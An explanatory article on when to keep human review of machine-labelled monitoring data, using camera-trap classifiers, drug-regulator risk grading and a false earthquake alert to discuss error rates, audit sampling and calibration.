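# Human Review or Full Automation in AI-Processed Scientific and Monitoring Data: When the Check Is Worth Keeping

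## What human review does in a machine-processed dataset

In human review, a person looks at a record, such as a photograph, sound clip, seismic event or document, and confirms, corrects or adds a label before anyone uses the data. In wildlife surveys, earthquake monitoring, official statistics and text-based research, classifiers (models that assign each record to a category) now do much of the labelling that people once did by hand, so the people who run these projects have to decide how much checking to keep. A pipeline is fully automated if no person checks individual records between collection and analysis, but many working pipelines keep some human checking.

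Wildlife cameras are a good first case because the stages are easy to see and the volumes are large. A camera trap is left unattended in the field and takes a picture when something warm moves in front of it, though sunlight and swaying leaves can also trigger it. Ontario's Ministry of Natural Resources used 584 of them over the summers of 2013 to 2018 to monitor mammals in the province's managed forests. In a typical year the network took about 657,000 images, and staff looked at every one. Martin and DeWitt (2025), in *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©*, estimate that this took about 750 hours a year, or nine working weeks for two people.

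Labelling the images from one wildlife survey at Washington State University typically takes six to seven months and sometimes a year, even with a team of undergraduates and a graduate student to verify their work, according to Ferguson in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days*. Ferguson reports that often 60–70% of the images are empty, while Microsoft's *Camera-Trap AI, What It Is and Why It Matters*, a developer's page, puts the share at 70–95%. The share varies widely between cameras. Among the Ontario cameras that Martin and DeWitt studied, one produced about 99% empty images and another about 10%.

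Removing empty images is therefore the obvious first job to give a machine. The Warddeken rangers, who run an Indigenous-led monitoring programme in West Arnhem, in Australia's Northern Territory, did this with MegaDetector, an open-source model that detects animals in photographs without identifying the species. Morse (2026) reports in *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring* that the filter cut the number of images needing human review from 925,088 to 172,290. Processing took two months instead of six, and the average workload during processing fell from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight. The rangers still help verify the results, and they spend more of their time identifying species. But any animal in the 752,798 images the filter removed was left out of the survey unless somebody went back to check.

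### From the camera to the published result

In the Ontario survey, a record begins when a difference in heat trips the sensor and the camera takes five pictures. An animal that does not trip the sensor leaves no record, so later review cannot detect it.

The first opportunity for human review comes when the team discards empty images. MegaDetector draws a box around anything that resembles an animal, a person or a vehicle, and gives each box a confidence score. The team picks a threshold score and sets aside every image in which no box reaches it. Someone can check all or some of these rejects before they are deleted. The MegaDetector developers' guide suggests that new users start with a few thousand images and scan a page of sample results for missed animals. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, note that auditing a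 model that runs on the device itself requires logs and a record of what the device discarded. Deleting rejected images from a hard drive to save space creates the same problem for an audit.

The next step is to identify the species. Ontario's staff do this themselves and also record the animals' age, sex and number. In the two-stage pipeline Microsoft describes, a species classifier first labels each box, and a person may then confirm the label, correct it, or accept it without checking.

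Confirming labels catches false positives, where the dataset reports a category that is absent. It does little for false negatives, where a category is present but not recorded, because a missed animal is usually in an image marked blank, with no species label to confirm. An exception is a lynx labelled as a bobcat, which is a false positive for bobcat and a false negative for lynx, so a reviewer who checks the bobcat labels will find it. Searching for missed animals is therefore a separate task. Wildlife Insights, an online platform for storing and labelling camera-trap images, describes a routine for this in *New AI model released*. The reviewer filters for images the model marked blank, scrolls through them at 200 thumbnails to a page, pulls out any that contain an animal, and uses a keyboard shortcut to mark empty pages as blank.

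Last, someone approves the dataset, and the record of how each label was made can get lost. On the platform's user forum, Kays (2026), in *accept what AI says*, explained that users can export labels nobody has confirmed, and the identifier field then reads "CV", for computer vision. Users can also open a page of images that the model labeled as the same species and approve them all at once, and the export then names the user. A reader of that export can't tell whether the user approved the images in bulk or looked carefully at each one. For data that go to GBIF, an international repository of biodiversity records, *Best Practices for Managing and Publishing Camera Trap Data* (Reyserhove, Norton and Desmet, 2023) recommends that the description state whether experts, volunteers or AI did the classifying, which organisms they covered, and what filtering took place before publication.

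An ecologist then computes the downstream estimate, the quantity or conclusion that the labels were for. In Ontario, these estimates include how widely each species occurs and how heavily it uses different places.

### Counting the errors

To find out what they would lose by using a filter, Martin and DeWitt ran MegaDetector on 193,226 images from ten of the Ontario cameras and compared its output with the tags that staff had already assigned. Those tags served as reference labels, which come from careful expert work and are treated as true in an evaluation, although they can be wrong. The counts below are for the lowest possible threshold, 0.005, at which any detection marks an image as occupied.

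| | Target animal or person present | Neither present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MegaDetector: occupied** | 12,351 (true positives) | 107,662 (false positives) | 120,013 |
| **MegaDetector: empty** | 179 (false negatives) | 73,034 (true negatives) | 73,213 |
| **Total** | 12,530 | 180,696 | 193,226 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that truly belong to a category, here 12,530 of 193,226, or 6.5%. Recall is the share of those records that receive the label, here 12,351 of 12,530, or 98.6%. Precision is the share of labeled records that truly belong to the category, here 12,351 of 120,013, or 10.3%.

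A precision of 10% is tolerable for this job because people were going to look at the images marked as occupied anyway, and 38% of the images drop out of the queue with 179 misses. Some of the false positives do show animals, since Martin and DeWitt counted images of rodents, small birds and other animals outside the survey's remit as empty. Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. At one camera, where nearly nine in ten images had a target in them, the same model at the same threshold reached a precision of 92%. At another, where fewer than one in a hundred did, precision was under 3%. Recall was above 99% at both. A precision figure from another survey is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the category was there.

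Raising MegaDetector's threshold to 0.67 reduces false alarms, but it also makes the model miss 1,742 of the occupied images, and recall falls to 86%. Martin and DeWitt recovered most of the missed images by keeping every low-scoring image taken within 15 minutes of a high-scoring one, because animals tend to appear in runs of images. This reduced the misses to 104 images, which came from 23 separate visits, while 83% of all images were still removed from the review queue. They estimate that this approach would have cut the manual work on the ten sets from 80 hours to 14.

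A confidence score is the number a model attaches to a label. A score of 0.67 doesn't necessarily mean a 67% chance that an animal is there, and the same score can mean different things in different conditions. In a preliminary test on images with snow cover, Martin and DeWitt had to lower the threshold to 0.16 to match the recall they got at 0.67 in summer. The default in Microsoft's *Output Format* documentation is 0.2, and a team that adopts it without a local test doesn't know which errors it will produce.

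### Four arrangements

Having a person review every record, as Ontario originally did, can catch any kind of labelling error, including false alarms, missed animals, wrong species, and things nobody had planned to look for. It can't catch the reviewers' own mistakes. Datasets that could truthfully be called "human-verified" may also have received very different amounts of attention. Ontario's staff reviewed roughly 900 images an hour. A testimonial on the Wildlife Insights website describes about 50 students who verified all the blanks and species labels in more than 130,000 images in one hour, or about 1.4 seconds an image for each student. Bulk approval presumably accounts for much of that speed.

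Under selective review, people check only the records that a rule picks. The Warddeken filter, for example, sends people only the images with a detection. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies of camera-trap AI, mentions an Arctic project that automatically accepts labels scoring above 0.9. In the British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as a case study, a model labels sound recordings and experts verify its output, particularly for species that are rare or difficult to identify. Selective review directs reviewers' limited time to records where errors are likely. However, a rule based on scores misses confident mistakes, because their high scores keep them from being reviewed. The error rate among the checked records also does not apply to the rest, because the rule picked the checked ones for being doubtful.

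For an audit sample, the team draws records at random, with known probabilities, and people check only those. This corrects few individual records, but it measures how often the labels are wrong across the whole dataset, including among records that nobody otherwise reviews, so the team can correct the downstream estimate. An audit sample can easily miss rare errors. Martin and DeWitt's final rule would have removed 160,395 images, of which 104 had wildlife in them. A random sample of 1,000 of the removed images would be slightly more likely than not to contain none of the 104. From such a sample, the team could safely conclude that misses were uncommon, but would not learn which species were missed. Of the 104 images, 45 showed mammals too small or obscure for staff to name, and 13 showed fishers, a large relative of the marten that appeared in only 479 images in the whole set.

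Without human review, the only protections against error are earlier tests of the model and an analyst's suspicion of odd results. An analyst would notice a jaguar recorded in Ontario but not a steady undercount of fishers, which would look the same in the final figures as a real scarcity.

### Why occupancy estimates can absorb some mistakes

Whether such errors matter depends on how the labels are used. In camera-trap work, they often go into an occupancy model, which estimates the share of sites where a species is present. Counting only the sites with a photograph of the species gives too low an answer, because a camera can stand in lynx country for a week and record no lynx. Ecologists therefore divide the season into periods, such as weeks, and record whether the species appeared at each site in each period. The model uses the sites with at least one sighting to estimate how often the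 species is detected in a given week when it is present. From that rate, it estimates how many of the sites with no sightings probably had the species too. If the classifier misses a lynx in the third week but lynx were detected in the second and fifth, the site still counts as occupied, and the model handles the miss much as it would a lynx that walked behind the camera. False positives do more harm because the standard version of the model counts every sighting as genuine, so a single bobcat mislabelled as a lynx can turn an empty site into an occupied one.

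Ferguson uses this tolerance to explain why Thornton and colleagues found that Google's SpeciesNet classifier, with nobody checking its labels, led to mostly the same conclusions as expert labelling. In the studies that Alsini reviewed, occupancy and density models tolerated label error rates of up to about 20%. But when errors were too frequent for the repeated periods to even out, the bias in occupancy reached as much as 166%.

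### The case each way

The case for dropping review is partly that it saves time and money. Ferguson describes a wait of months shrinking to about a week. In a feral-cat eradication programme, *Man versus machine* put the saving from AI identification at $0.27 million over the programme's life, and found the AI faster and more accurate than experienced observers. Some surveys are also becoming too large for people to review. The pilot at the Bajdah Wildlife Reserve in *Bridging monitoring gaps in global drylands with big data and collaboration* allows for up to 600,000 images a month, nearly as many as Ontario's whole network took in a year. A fixed model also applies the same rule to every image, whereas Alsini notes that manual review is hard to keep consistent between observers.

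The main reason to keep human review is that some errors go unnoticed until a person looks. Training images favour common and often-photographed species, and *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* warns that models may confuse look-alikes and miss rare animals. It adds that human checks may also be inaccurate because ecologists' field experience is declining. Ammar and colleagues want human judgement to stay at the centre of accountability, so that a person answers for any label that feeds into a conservation decision. The Warddeken programme uses the term "strong data" for data that people have helped to collect, verify and process. Unexpected finds are another reason to keep human review. WWF-Australia (2023) reported the first local record of the Ningbing false antechinus, a 15-gram meat-eating marsupial, on Karunjie-Durack in Western Australia. Microsoft advises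 testing its detector on a labelled sample before relying on it for animals that small.

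## Deciding what the data are for and what an error costs

A wrong label does no harm until someone uses it, so how much checking a project needs depends on what its labels are for. Most labels are used in one or more of four ways: to estimate something across many records, to act on a single record, to supply a public archive that other people will reuse, or to train the next model.

### Four uses for the same labels

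Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of images with deer and 2% of images without, and an ecologist uses it to estimate what share of 10,000 images show deer. If the true share is 30%, the classifier misses 60 of the 3,000 deer images and reports deer in 140 of the other 7,000, so the estimate is 30.8%. If the true share falls to 20% five years later, the estimate is 21.2%, and the measured decline is 9.6 percentage points instead of 10. That difference probably wouldn't change any decision about deer. The same error rate matters more for a rare animal, since one present in 1% of the images would appear to be in almost 3% of them.

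The same 2% error rate has different consequences in a system that listens for gunshots in a reserve and alerts the rangers. Ammar and colleagues describe a general shift in applied ecology from analysing data afterwards to acting on them as they arrive. When each label leads to its own decision, mistakes no longer offset one another, and 98 correct labels don't make up for missing the shot that killed an elephant. A false alarm wastes some fuel and a few hours of a patrol's time, while a missed shot may mean the loss of an animal. For this reason, Ammar and colleagues recommend that projects set their performance thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will act on the output.

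A project that releases its data in a public archive doesn't know what decisions people will make with them. One user may map a species across a whole country and barely notice a few bad records. Another may look up whether anyone has ever recorded a protected bat in one wood, and act on a single entry. If that entry is wrong, the project can't put a figure on the second user's loss, and it may not be able to correct the entry once other databases have copied it.

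Errors that follow a pattern do the most damage in training data, because the next model can learn the pattern. If a classifier tends to label young bobcats as lynx, and a team trains a second classifier on its unchecked labels, the second will probably make the same mistake, and the agreement between them will look like confirmation. Errors in test labels can make a model look less accurate than it is. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is really wrong 1% of the time can appear to be wrong almost 3% of the time.

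One dataset often serves several of these uses. The British Bat Survey produces national population trends, shares its records through national and international platforms, and sends expert-verified calls back to the developers of its classifier as training data. Experts probably need to check a record of a rare bat at a named site, but the trend for a common species could probably be estimated without their review.

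### A rule for a single record

The simplest rule is to check a record when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that its label is wrong, *L* is the loss a wrong label would cause, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and checking each record costs 5 cents, which corresponds to labour at about $45 an hour at the pace of Ontario's staff. Checking 10,000 records would then cost $500. If a wrong label costs $1, the checks would prevent at most $200 of losses, so they aren't worth making. If a wrong label costs $500, they would prevent up to $100,000 of losses. The break-even point is a loss of $2.50 per wrong label, because 2% of $2.50 is the 5 cents spent on each check.

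Those savings assume that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who catches four in five would save $8 a record in the second case instead of $10. That difference doesn't change the decision there, but it could close to the break-even point.

The rule should use the error rate for the kind of record in question, which may be far from the average. Of the roughly 160,000 images that Martin and DeWitt's final filter removed, only 104 showed wildlife. Checking all the removed images at 5 cents each would cost about $8,000, or $77 for every wildlife image recovered. That is a lot to pay for one more image in a series of moose pictures, but it might be reasonable for a fisher, since the survey had few images of them. The loss from an error also depends on which way the label is wrong, so a project may need to check one category but not another.

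The rule leaves out three things that can reverse its answer. The first is that errors often share a cause, while the rule considers records one at a time. Suppose 50 cameras take 200 images each, and 200 of the 10,000 resulting records are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If the errors are spread evenly, each camera has four, and most analyses will survive them. If they all come from one camera with a fogged lens, all the data from that site are wrong. In California, earthquake detection software reported five nonexistent earthquakes within a minute in May 2015 because waves from one very deep earthquake in Japan reached stations throughout the state at the same moment, according to *ElarmS Earthquake Early Warning System Updates and Performance*. Shared causes also make some checks more valuable than the rule implies, because a reviewer who finds one bad record and asks why may be able to fix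 hundreds.

Some harms have no agreed price, such as a patient's death or the loss of public trust in a warning system. In *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) expect that too many earthquake alerts would lead to "alert fatigue", in which people stop responding, but they add that nobody yet understands the effect well for this kind of warning. The break-even point can still help, because a death is clearly worse than losing $2.50, and in such cases the rule gives a clear answer without an exact figure.

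The third omission is delay. A label is of no use while it waits for a reviewer, so any harm from the wait counts against human review, as the reviewer's wages do. That harm may be small for an annual wildlife survey, but an hour's wait may make a gunshot alert worthless, and a few seconds can do the same to an earthquake warning.

### How medicines regulators grade the risk

Medicines regulators routinely face losses that they can't price, so they sort them into grades instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

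The FDA bases model risk on two ratings. "Model influence" is how much the model's output counts beside the other evidence, and "decision consequence" is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. A company rates each separately and finds the overall risk on a grid, where it rises with either rating. This resembles the cost rule, except that the first term is influence rather than the chance that the model is wrong. Influence reflects how easily a wrong output would lead to a wrong decision, given whatever else could prevent it.

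In the first of two invented cases, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone decides, and a mistake could leave someone having the reaction far from treatment, so both ratings are high, which makes the overall risk high.

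In the second case, a camera and a model check the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence rating is high again, because a wrong volume could lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample of vials from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

So an audit sample can lower the grade without anyone looking at every vial. It suits this problem because a filling machine that has drifted out of adjustment will affect many vials, and a sample will probably reveal the fault. A single bad vial could easily get through. Sampling would help much less in the drug trial. Checking a sample of the participants sent home would show how often the model was wrong, but too late for anyone who had already had the reaction.

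The grade determines how much evidence the FDA wants. For some low-risk models it may ask for very little, and for high-risk ones it may ask for a full account of the model, its data and its training, and apply stricter performance standards. The guidance does not prescribe a human check of each output, and even in final form it would be a recommendation, not a rule. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover at the top of the agency had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. A search for the final version may need both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence", because by mid-November FDA (2026) web pages were using the second term in place of the first, under an executive order.

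European regulators have taken a narrower and stricter approach in a draft annex to their rules on good manufacturing practice, the standards that medicine factories must meet. *Annex 22*, published by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers AI in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, and it would bar generative AI, including large language models. When generative AI is used for non-critical tasks, a qualified person would have to take responsibility for the suitability of its output.

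Several of the draft's other requirements bear on whether to drop a human check. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer that wants to replace its inspectors with a model must first measure how well the inspectors perform. The labels in the test data need independent confirmation, for example from several experts. When a model's confidence score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a guess.

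The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a human operator, but the manufacturer must then monitor the operator's performance as it would in any manual job. Someone may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. In the FDA's vial example, the human measurements limit the damage from a model's errors. Under the European draft, human review also compensates for uncertainty about how good the model is, which suggests that a manufacturer could reduce the review by testing the model more thoroughly.

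The annex may change before it is final. According to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026), the draft drew about 1,300 public comments and the final text was expected at the end of the year. At that meeting, trade associations asked the regulators to consider allowing generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. GMP Publishing reported that many commenters held a similar view and objected to a ban on named technologies. The EMA was still weighing the question when it called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July. In August, Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, still described the annex as a draft and thought the ban might not survive.

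### The earthquake that never happened

Neither approach helps much when there is no time for a person to look at the data. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, is fully automated for that reason. It detects an earthquake from the first waves to reach nearby seismometers, estimates where the shaking will be strong, and sends messages that set off phone alerts and can slow trains.

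Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, an automatic USGS system reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. There had been no earthquake, and police near the supposed epicentre had felt nothing, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. The USGS quickly cancelled the warning, but at least one television station had already reported the quake. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), five members of Congress complained of confusion among emergency managers as well as the public.

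The first explanations were tentative. A USGS official told KQED that at least four stations had detected ground motion (*False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*). USGS's technical account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published in January, instead reported that the software had misread data from five seismometers as one earthquake. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The USGS wrote that its safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case". Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, had earlier reported a preliminary finding that a faulty power system at one station played a part. Angie Lux,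 a scientist who works on ShakeAlert at Berkeley, told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data.

#### Why a person could not have checked in time

McGuire and colleagues write that where stations are dense, ShakeAlert usually issues its first alert 4 to 6 seconds after an earthquake begins. Many users receive it 0.5 to 5 seconds later and then need 5 to 15 seconds to take cover. ShakeAlert's automatic report on the false event (ShakeAlert, 2025) gives the time between the message and the predicted shaking in the nearest cities. The last column of the table shows how much of that time would be left if a seismologist had first spent ten seconds looking at the signals, which would be very fast.

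| City | Predicted time until shaking | Time left after a ten-second check |
|---|---|---|
| Carson City | about 7 seconds | none |
| Reno | about 12 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| South Lake Tahoe | about 15 seconds | about 5 seconds |

If the earthquake had been real, the check would have used up most of the useful warning time in the places that needed it most. ShakeAlert has a seismologist on duty, but that person corrects mistakes after the alert has gone out.

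The argument is weaker for distant cities. The shaking would have taken some 50 seconds to reach Sacramento at the speed implied by the report's times, about 3.6 kilometres a second, and somebody might conceivably have stopped the alert there. But the predicted shaking there was weak, at a level people often don't feel. If an alert isn't needed that far away, a stricter rule for sending it is simpler than keeping a person on standby. McGuire and colleagues found that the minimum magnitude for alerts could be raised to about 5.5 without making warnings of large earthquakes worse, although a false 5.9 would still have exceeded that threshold.

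The record up to then supports the decision to do without a person. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that 94 of the 95 events the system reported at magnitude 4.5 or above between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes. (Lux told Graff that the December alert was the first the system had sent by mistake, so the remaining event presumably never reached the public.) For California alone, Marty's presentation on the state's warning system, *CEEWS*, counted 106 true alerts, three false ones and eight misses up to August 2024, a precision of 97% and a recall of 93%. The three false alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place.

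A false alert usually does less harm than a missing or late one. *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (2019) concludes that people who can tolerate false alarms do best overall by choosing to receive alerts even when the predicted shaking is light. They will take cover unnecessarily many times but miss fewer of the earthquakes that matter.

#### Automatic checks in place of a reviewer

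ShakeAlert's protection against false alerts therefore has to work within seconds. Its fastest detection program requires signals from at least four stations before it reports an earthquake. A second program, which uses the strength of the shaking, usually adds an estimate within five seconds. The system then compares the two programs' station positions and times of peak motion to test whether they have detected the same earthquake. Agreement between them is useful evidence, but both rely on seismometers, and bad data can cause errors in both.

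ShakeAlert also restricts warnings to within 100 kilometres of the earthquake for the first five seconds after the initial alert, because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high. During a 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, the estimate fell from 6.4 to 5.5 in those five seconds, and the restriction prevented an unnecessary emergency alert in Sacramento. It couldn't prevent one in December 2025, because the estimate was 5.9 at both the start and the end of the five seconds.

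The four-station rule works best when stations go wrong independently, and it failed because some of the stations shared a faulty communications link. Suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at any moment. Four given stations would all be wrong about once in a trillion moments. If three of them depend on one link, and that link fails one time in a thousand, the chance rises to one in a million. The false readings at the five Nevada stations came from three separate faults. A program that counted all the stations on the faulty link as one would have had three independent signals, one fewer than the four it required.

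An independent source of data would be better still, and ShakeAlert has one. Its satellite-positioning stations measure how far the ground has moved and send their data by a largely separate route. But the system uses their magnitude estimate only when the seismometers indicate at least magnitude 6 and the satellite data at least 7, so they did not affect an estimate of 5.9.

After the false alert, operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations, and the USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. But each additional requirement can delay alerts, most of all where stations are few. When a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, the first solution took 15 seconds and put the magnitude at 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*. A rule that waited for more stations would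 have delayed that warning further.

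## Measuring the machine's errors on the data at hand

The rule for checking a single record depends on *p*, the chance that its label is wrong. A team that wants to drop human review has to measure the error rate on its own records, because the easiest figure to find, the accuracy published by the model's developers, describes the developers' images. Measuring it usually takes some hours or days of careful labelling.

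### Why published accuracy doesn't carry over

Developers usually train a model on some of their labelled images and test it on the rest. If they split the images at random, pictures from the same camera end up in both groups. The camera never moves, so the model can learn that a particular fallen log tends to appear with a deer, and then do well on test pictures of the same log. As *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts, Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that such tests substantially overstate accuracy at new locations.

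In a review of camera-trap AI published in October 2026, Alsini counted how often researchers avoid this problem. In 124 of the 201 studies (62%), they tested the model on something beyond its training data, most often on entire held-back sites (61 studies) or a different dataset (39). In another 30% they used only a random split of the same material, and in 8% they reported neither kind of test. The 62% share hasn't risen since 2020 and is about the same for systems already working in the field. Alsini screened the studies alone and searched one database, so the percentages are approximate. Where researchers measured the drop in performance at new sites or on new datasets, it ranged from about six to nearly seventy percentage points.

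The six-point loss comes from a version of Google's SpeciesNet that Rajmohan and colleagues retrained for the rainforests of Australia's Wet Tropics. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each species and then averages those scores equally. It got 0.964 on images from the camera deployments used in training and 0.909 on images from areas held out of training. The conditions were favourable. According to the developers' description, WildObs' *QLD WOB v1*, the source images covered 121 species, but the developers kept only a balanced set of the 15 most common, so the scores don't measure performance on the other 106.

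At the other extreme, in *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained an adapted version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on images from the Serengeti. It was right 84.8% of the time on other Serengeti images and 16.2% of the time on images from the southwestern United States. The two surveys have different animals, so the drop reflects both a new place and new species. When they trained the same kind of model on the American survey, it scored 79% at familiar locations there and 69% at unfamiliar ones. New locations within one region therefore lowered accuracy by about ten points, and most of the Serengeti model's remaining loss came from training on another continent's landscapes and animals.

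Models trained on images from many places tend to work better at new sites. In one case that Alsini tabulates, a detector trained at a single forest site was 96% accurate there but 47% accurate in dry heathland, no better than guessing. MegaDetector, trained on images from around the world, reached 99% precision and 98% recall at the same heathland sites. Broad training data does not guarantee good results, however. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* described a species classifier trained on 3 million images from 18 American studies. Its headline accuracy was 96.8%, but its accuracy on outside datasets ranged from 36% to 91%, so a new user could not know what accuracy to expect.

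### Drawing and labelling a local sample

The first step, before any labelling, is to check that the classifier is applicable. *Confidence Thresholds* points out that the classifier's list of categories must include the target species and its training data must represent the target environment. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy released a classifier for 135 mainland species in February 2026, but the training images included none from Tasmania. If a species is missing from the list, no test is needed to establish that the classifier's recall for it is zero.

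The team should then test the whole pipeline in the form it plans to use, because tests of single components overstate the pipeline's accuracy. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a camera-trap alert system, the species classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.991 on pictures already cropped to the animal. When a detector had to find the animals first, the F1 was 0.916.

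The test itself has four steps:

1. List every record that went into the pipeline, including those it marked empty or discarded, and group them by predicted category and site.
2. Draw records at random from each group, and write down how many the group contained.
3. Have experts label the sample without seeing the machine's label or score, since a suggested answer can sway them. For look-alike species, use two experts working separately and a third to settle disagreements.
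4. Calculate precision and recall for each category, with a margin of error for each.

Grouping by predicted category ensures that uncommon labels get enough checks. Grouping by site matters because performance can vary a lot over short distances. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2027) tested a classifier for African forests on three sets of videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda. The classifier was 89% accurate on the 17,899 videos from the forest interior and 72% accurate on the 1,016 from riverbanks. A simple random sample from those two sets combined would have been mostly forest videos.

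Teams are most tempted to skip the records that the machine labelled empty. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis*, tested a British mammal classifier on 234 records from cameras in and around people's gardens. Every record it labelled as a hedgehog did show one (100% precision), so a reviewer who checked only those records would have found no errors. But the classifier found only 20% of the hedgehogs at the lowest threshold tested and 12% at the highest. After further training on 2,341 images, it still missed about 60% of them at a threshold of 0.85.

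Even that precision figure may not hold for a full season's data. The counts for hedgehogs, foxes and badgers add up to all 234 records, so the test seems to have contained no empty images and no cats. A full season would produce far more images that could be misclassified as hedgehogs.

To see how to combine the groups' results, suppose a pipeline has sorted 100,000 garden images and experts check 300 from each of three groups.

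| Machine's label | Images in group | Images checked | Hedgehogs found | Estimated hedgehog images in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | 2,000 | 300 | 294 | 1,960 |
| Another animal | 8,000 | 300 | 3 | 80 |
| Empty | 90,000 | 300 | 3 | 900 |

Precision is 294 out of 300, or 98%. To calculate recall, the team has to scale each group up to its full size, which gives 2,940 hedgehog images. The machine labelled 1,960 of these correctly, so recall is 67%. If the team pooled the sample without scaling, it would count 294 of 300 hedgehog images as correctly labelled and report a recall of 98%.

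Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only three hedgehogs in the 300 images checked from the empty group. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, which over 90,000 images puts recall between 42% and 88%. If the team instead checked 3,000 images from that group and found 30 hedgehogs, the recall range would narrow to 59–74%. Checking 3,000 images would take under three hours at the 3.2 seconds per image that Hitchcock and colleagues measured for their human observers.

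### How many records to check

Finding no errors in a random sample only puts an upper limit on the error rate, though teams often conclude that the errors are negligible. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn records contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 records with no errors, the limit is about 1%, because a pipeline with a 1% error rate would produce such a sample about once in 20 times.

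A limit of 1% can be too loose for the discarded images. If 1% of the 160,395 images that Martin and DeWitt's final filter removed had shown wildlife, the survey would have lost about 1,600 images, an eighth of all those with a target in them. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 clean records, and more if it finds any errors:

| Errors found in the sample | Records needed to show a rate below 1% | Records needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
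|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. The team should choose the sample size before it starts, since someone who keeps checking until the numbers look good will eventually get a good number by luck.

A pipeline can also fail the test even when its true error rate meets the standard. The Ontario filter's miss rate was 0.065%, below the 0.1% limit, yet a random sample of 3,000 rejected images would have had about a one in seven chance of containing no wildlife. The team would have had to check roughly 44,000 images, more than a quarter of the rejects, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate was below 0.1%. When the true rate is close to the limit, proving that it is below the limit may take more work than the review it was meant to replace.

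The arithmetic applies to each category separately. A team that wants a 1% limit on false labels for 15 species needs 300 clean records for each, or 4,500 in total. Rare species may not have 300 records. Hitchcock and colleagues had eight badger records, and the original model found six of them, a recall of 75%. With so few records, the true recall could be from 35% to 97%.

It also assumes that the records are independent, but camera-trap images come in bursts. Suppose 300 checked images come from 30 visits of ten near-identical frames, and the machine gets each visit either entirely right or entirely wrong. The team has then in effect checked only 30 independent records, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Drawing at random from the whole survey avoids most of this, though images from one camera will still resemble each other. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* accounts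 for this by recalculating accuracy many times over random selections of whole camera sites. Accuracy on 27,678 images from new datasets was 90.1%, with a range of 89.4% to 90.8%. That range is twice as wide as it would be if the images were independent, so they carried about as much information as a quarter as many independent images would.

### Testing the confidence scores

Many projects want to accept high-scoring labels and review the rest, which is safe only if the scores reflect accuracy on their own data. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are right, so that labels scored at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. To test calibration, the team divides its records into bands by score, draws a random sample from each band, and compares the share of labels that experts confirm with the average score. If 180 of 200 labels scored between 0.85 and 0.95 are right,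 the true share is probably between 85% and 93%. If 45 of 50 are right, it could be between 79% and 96%, a range too wide to be much help in deciding which labels to review.

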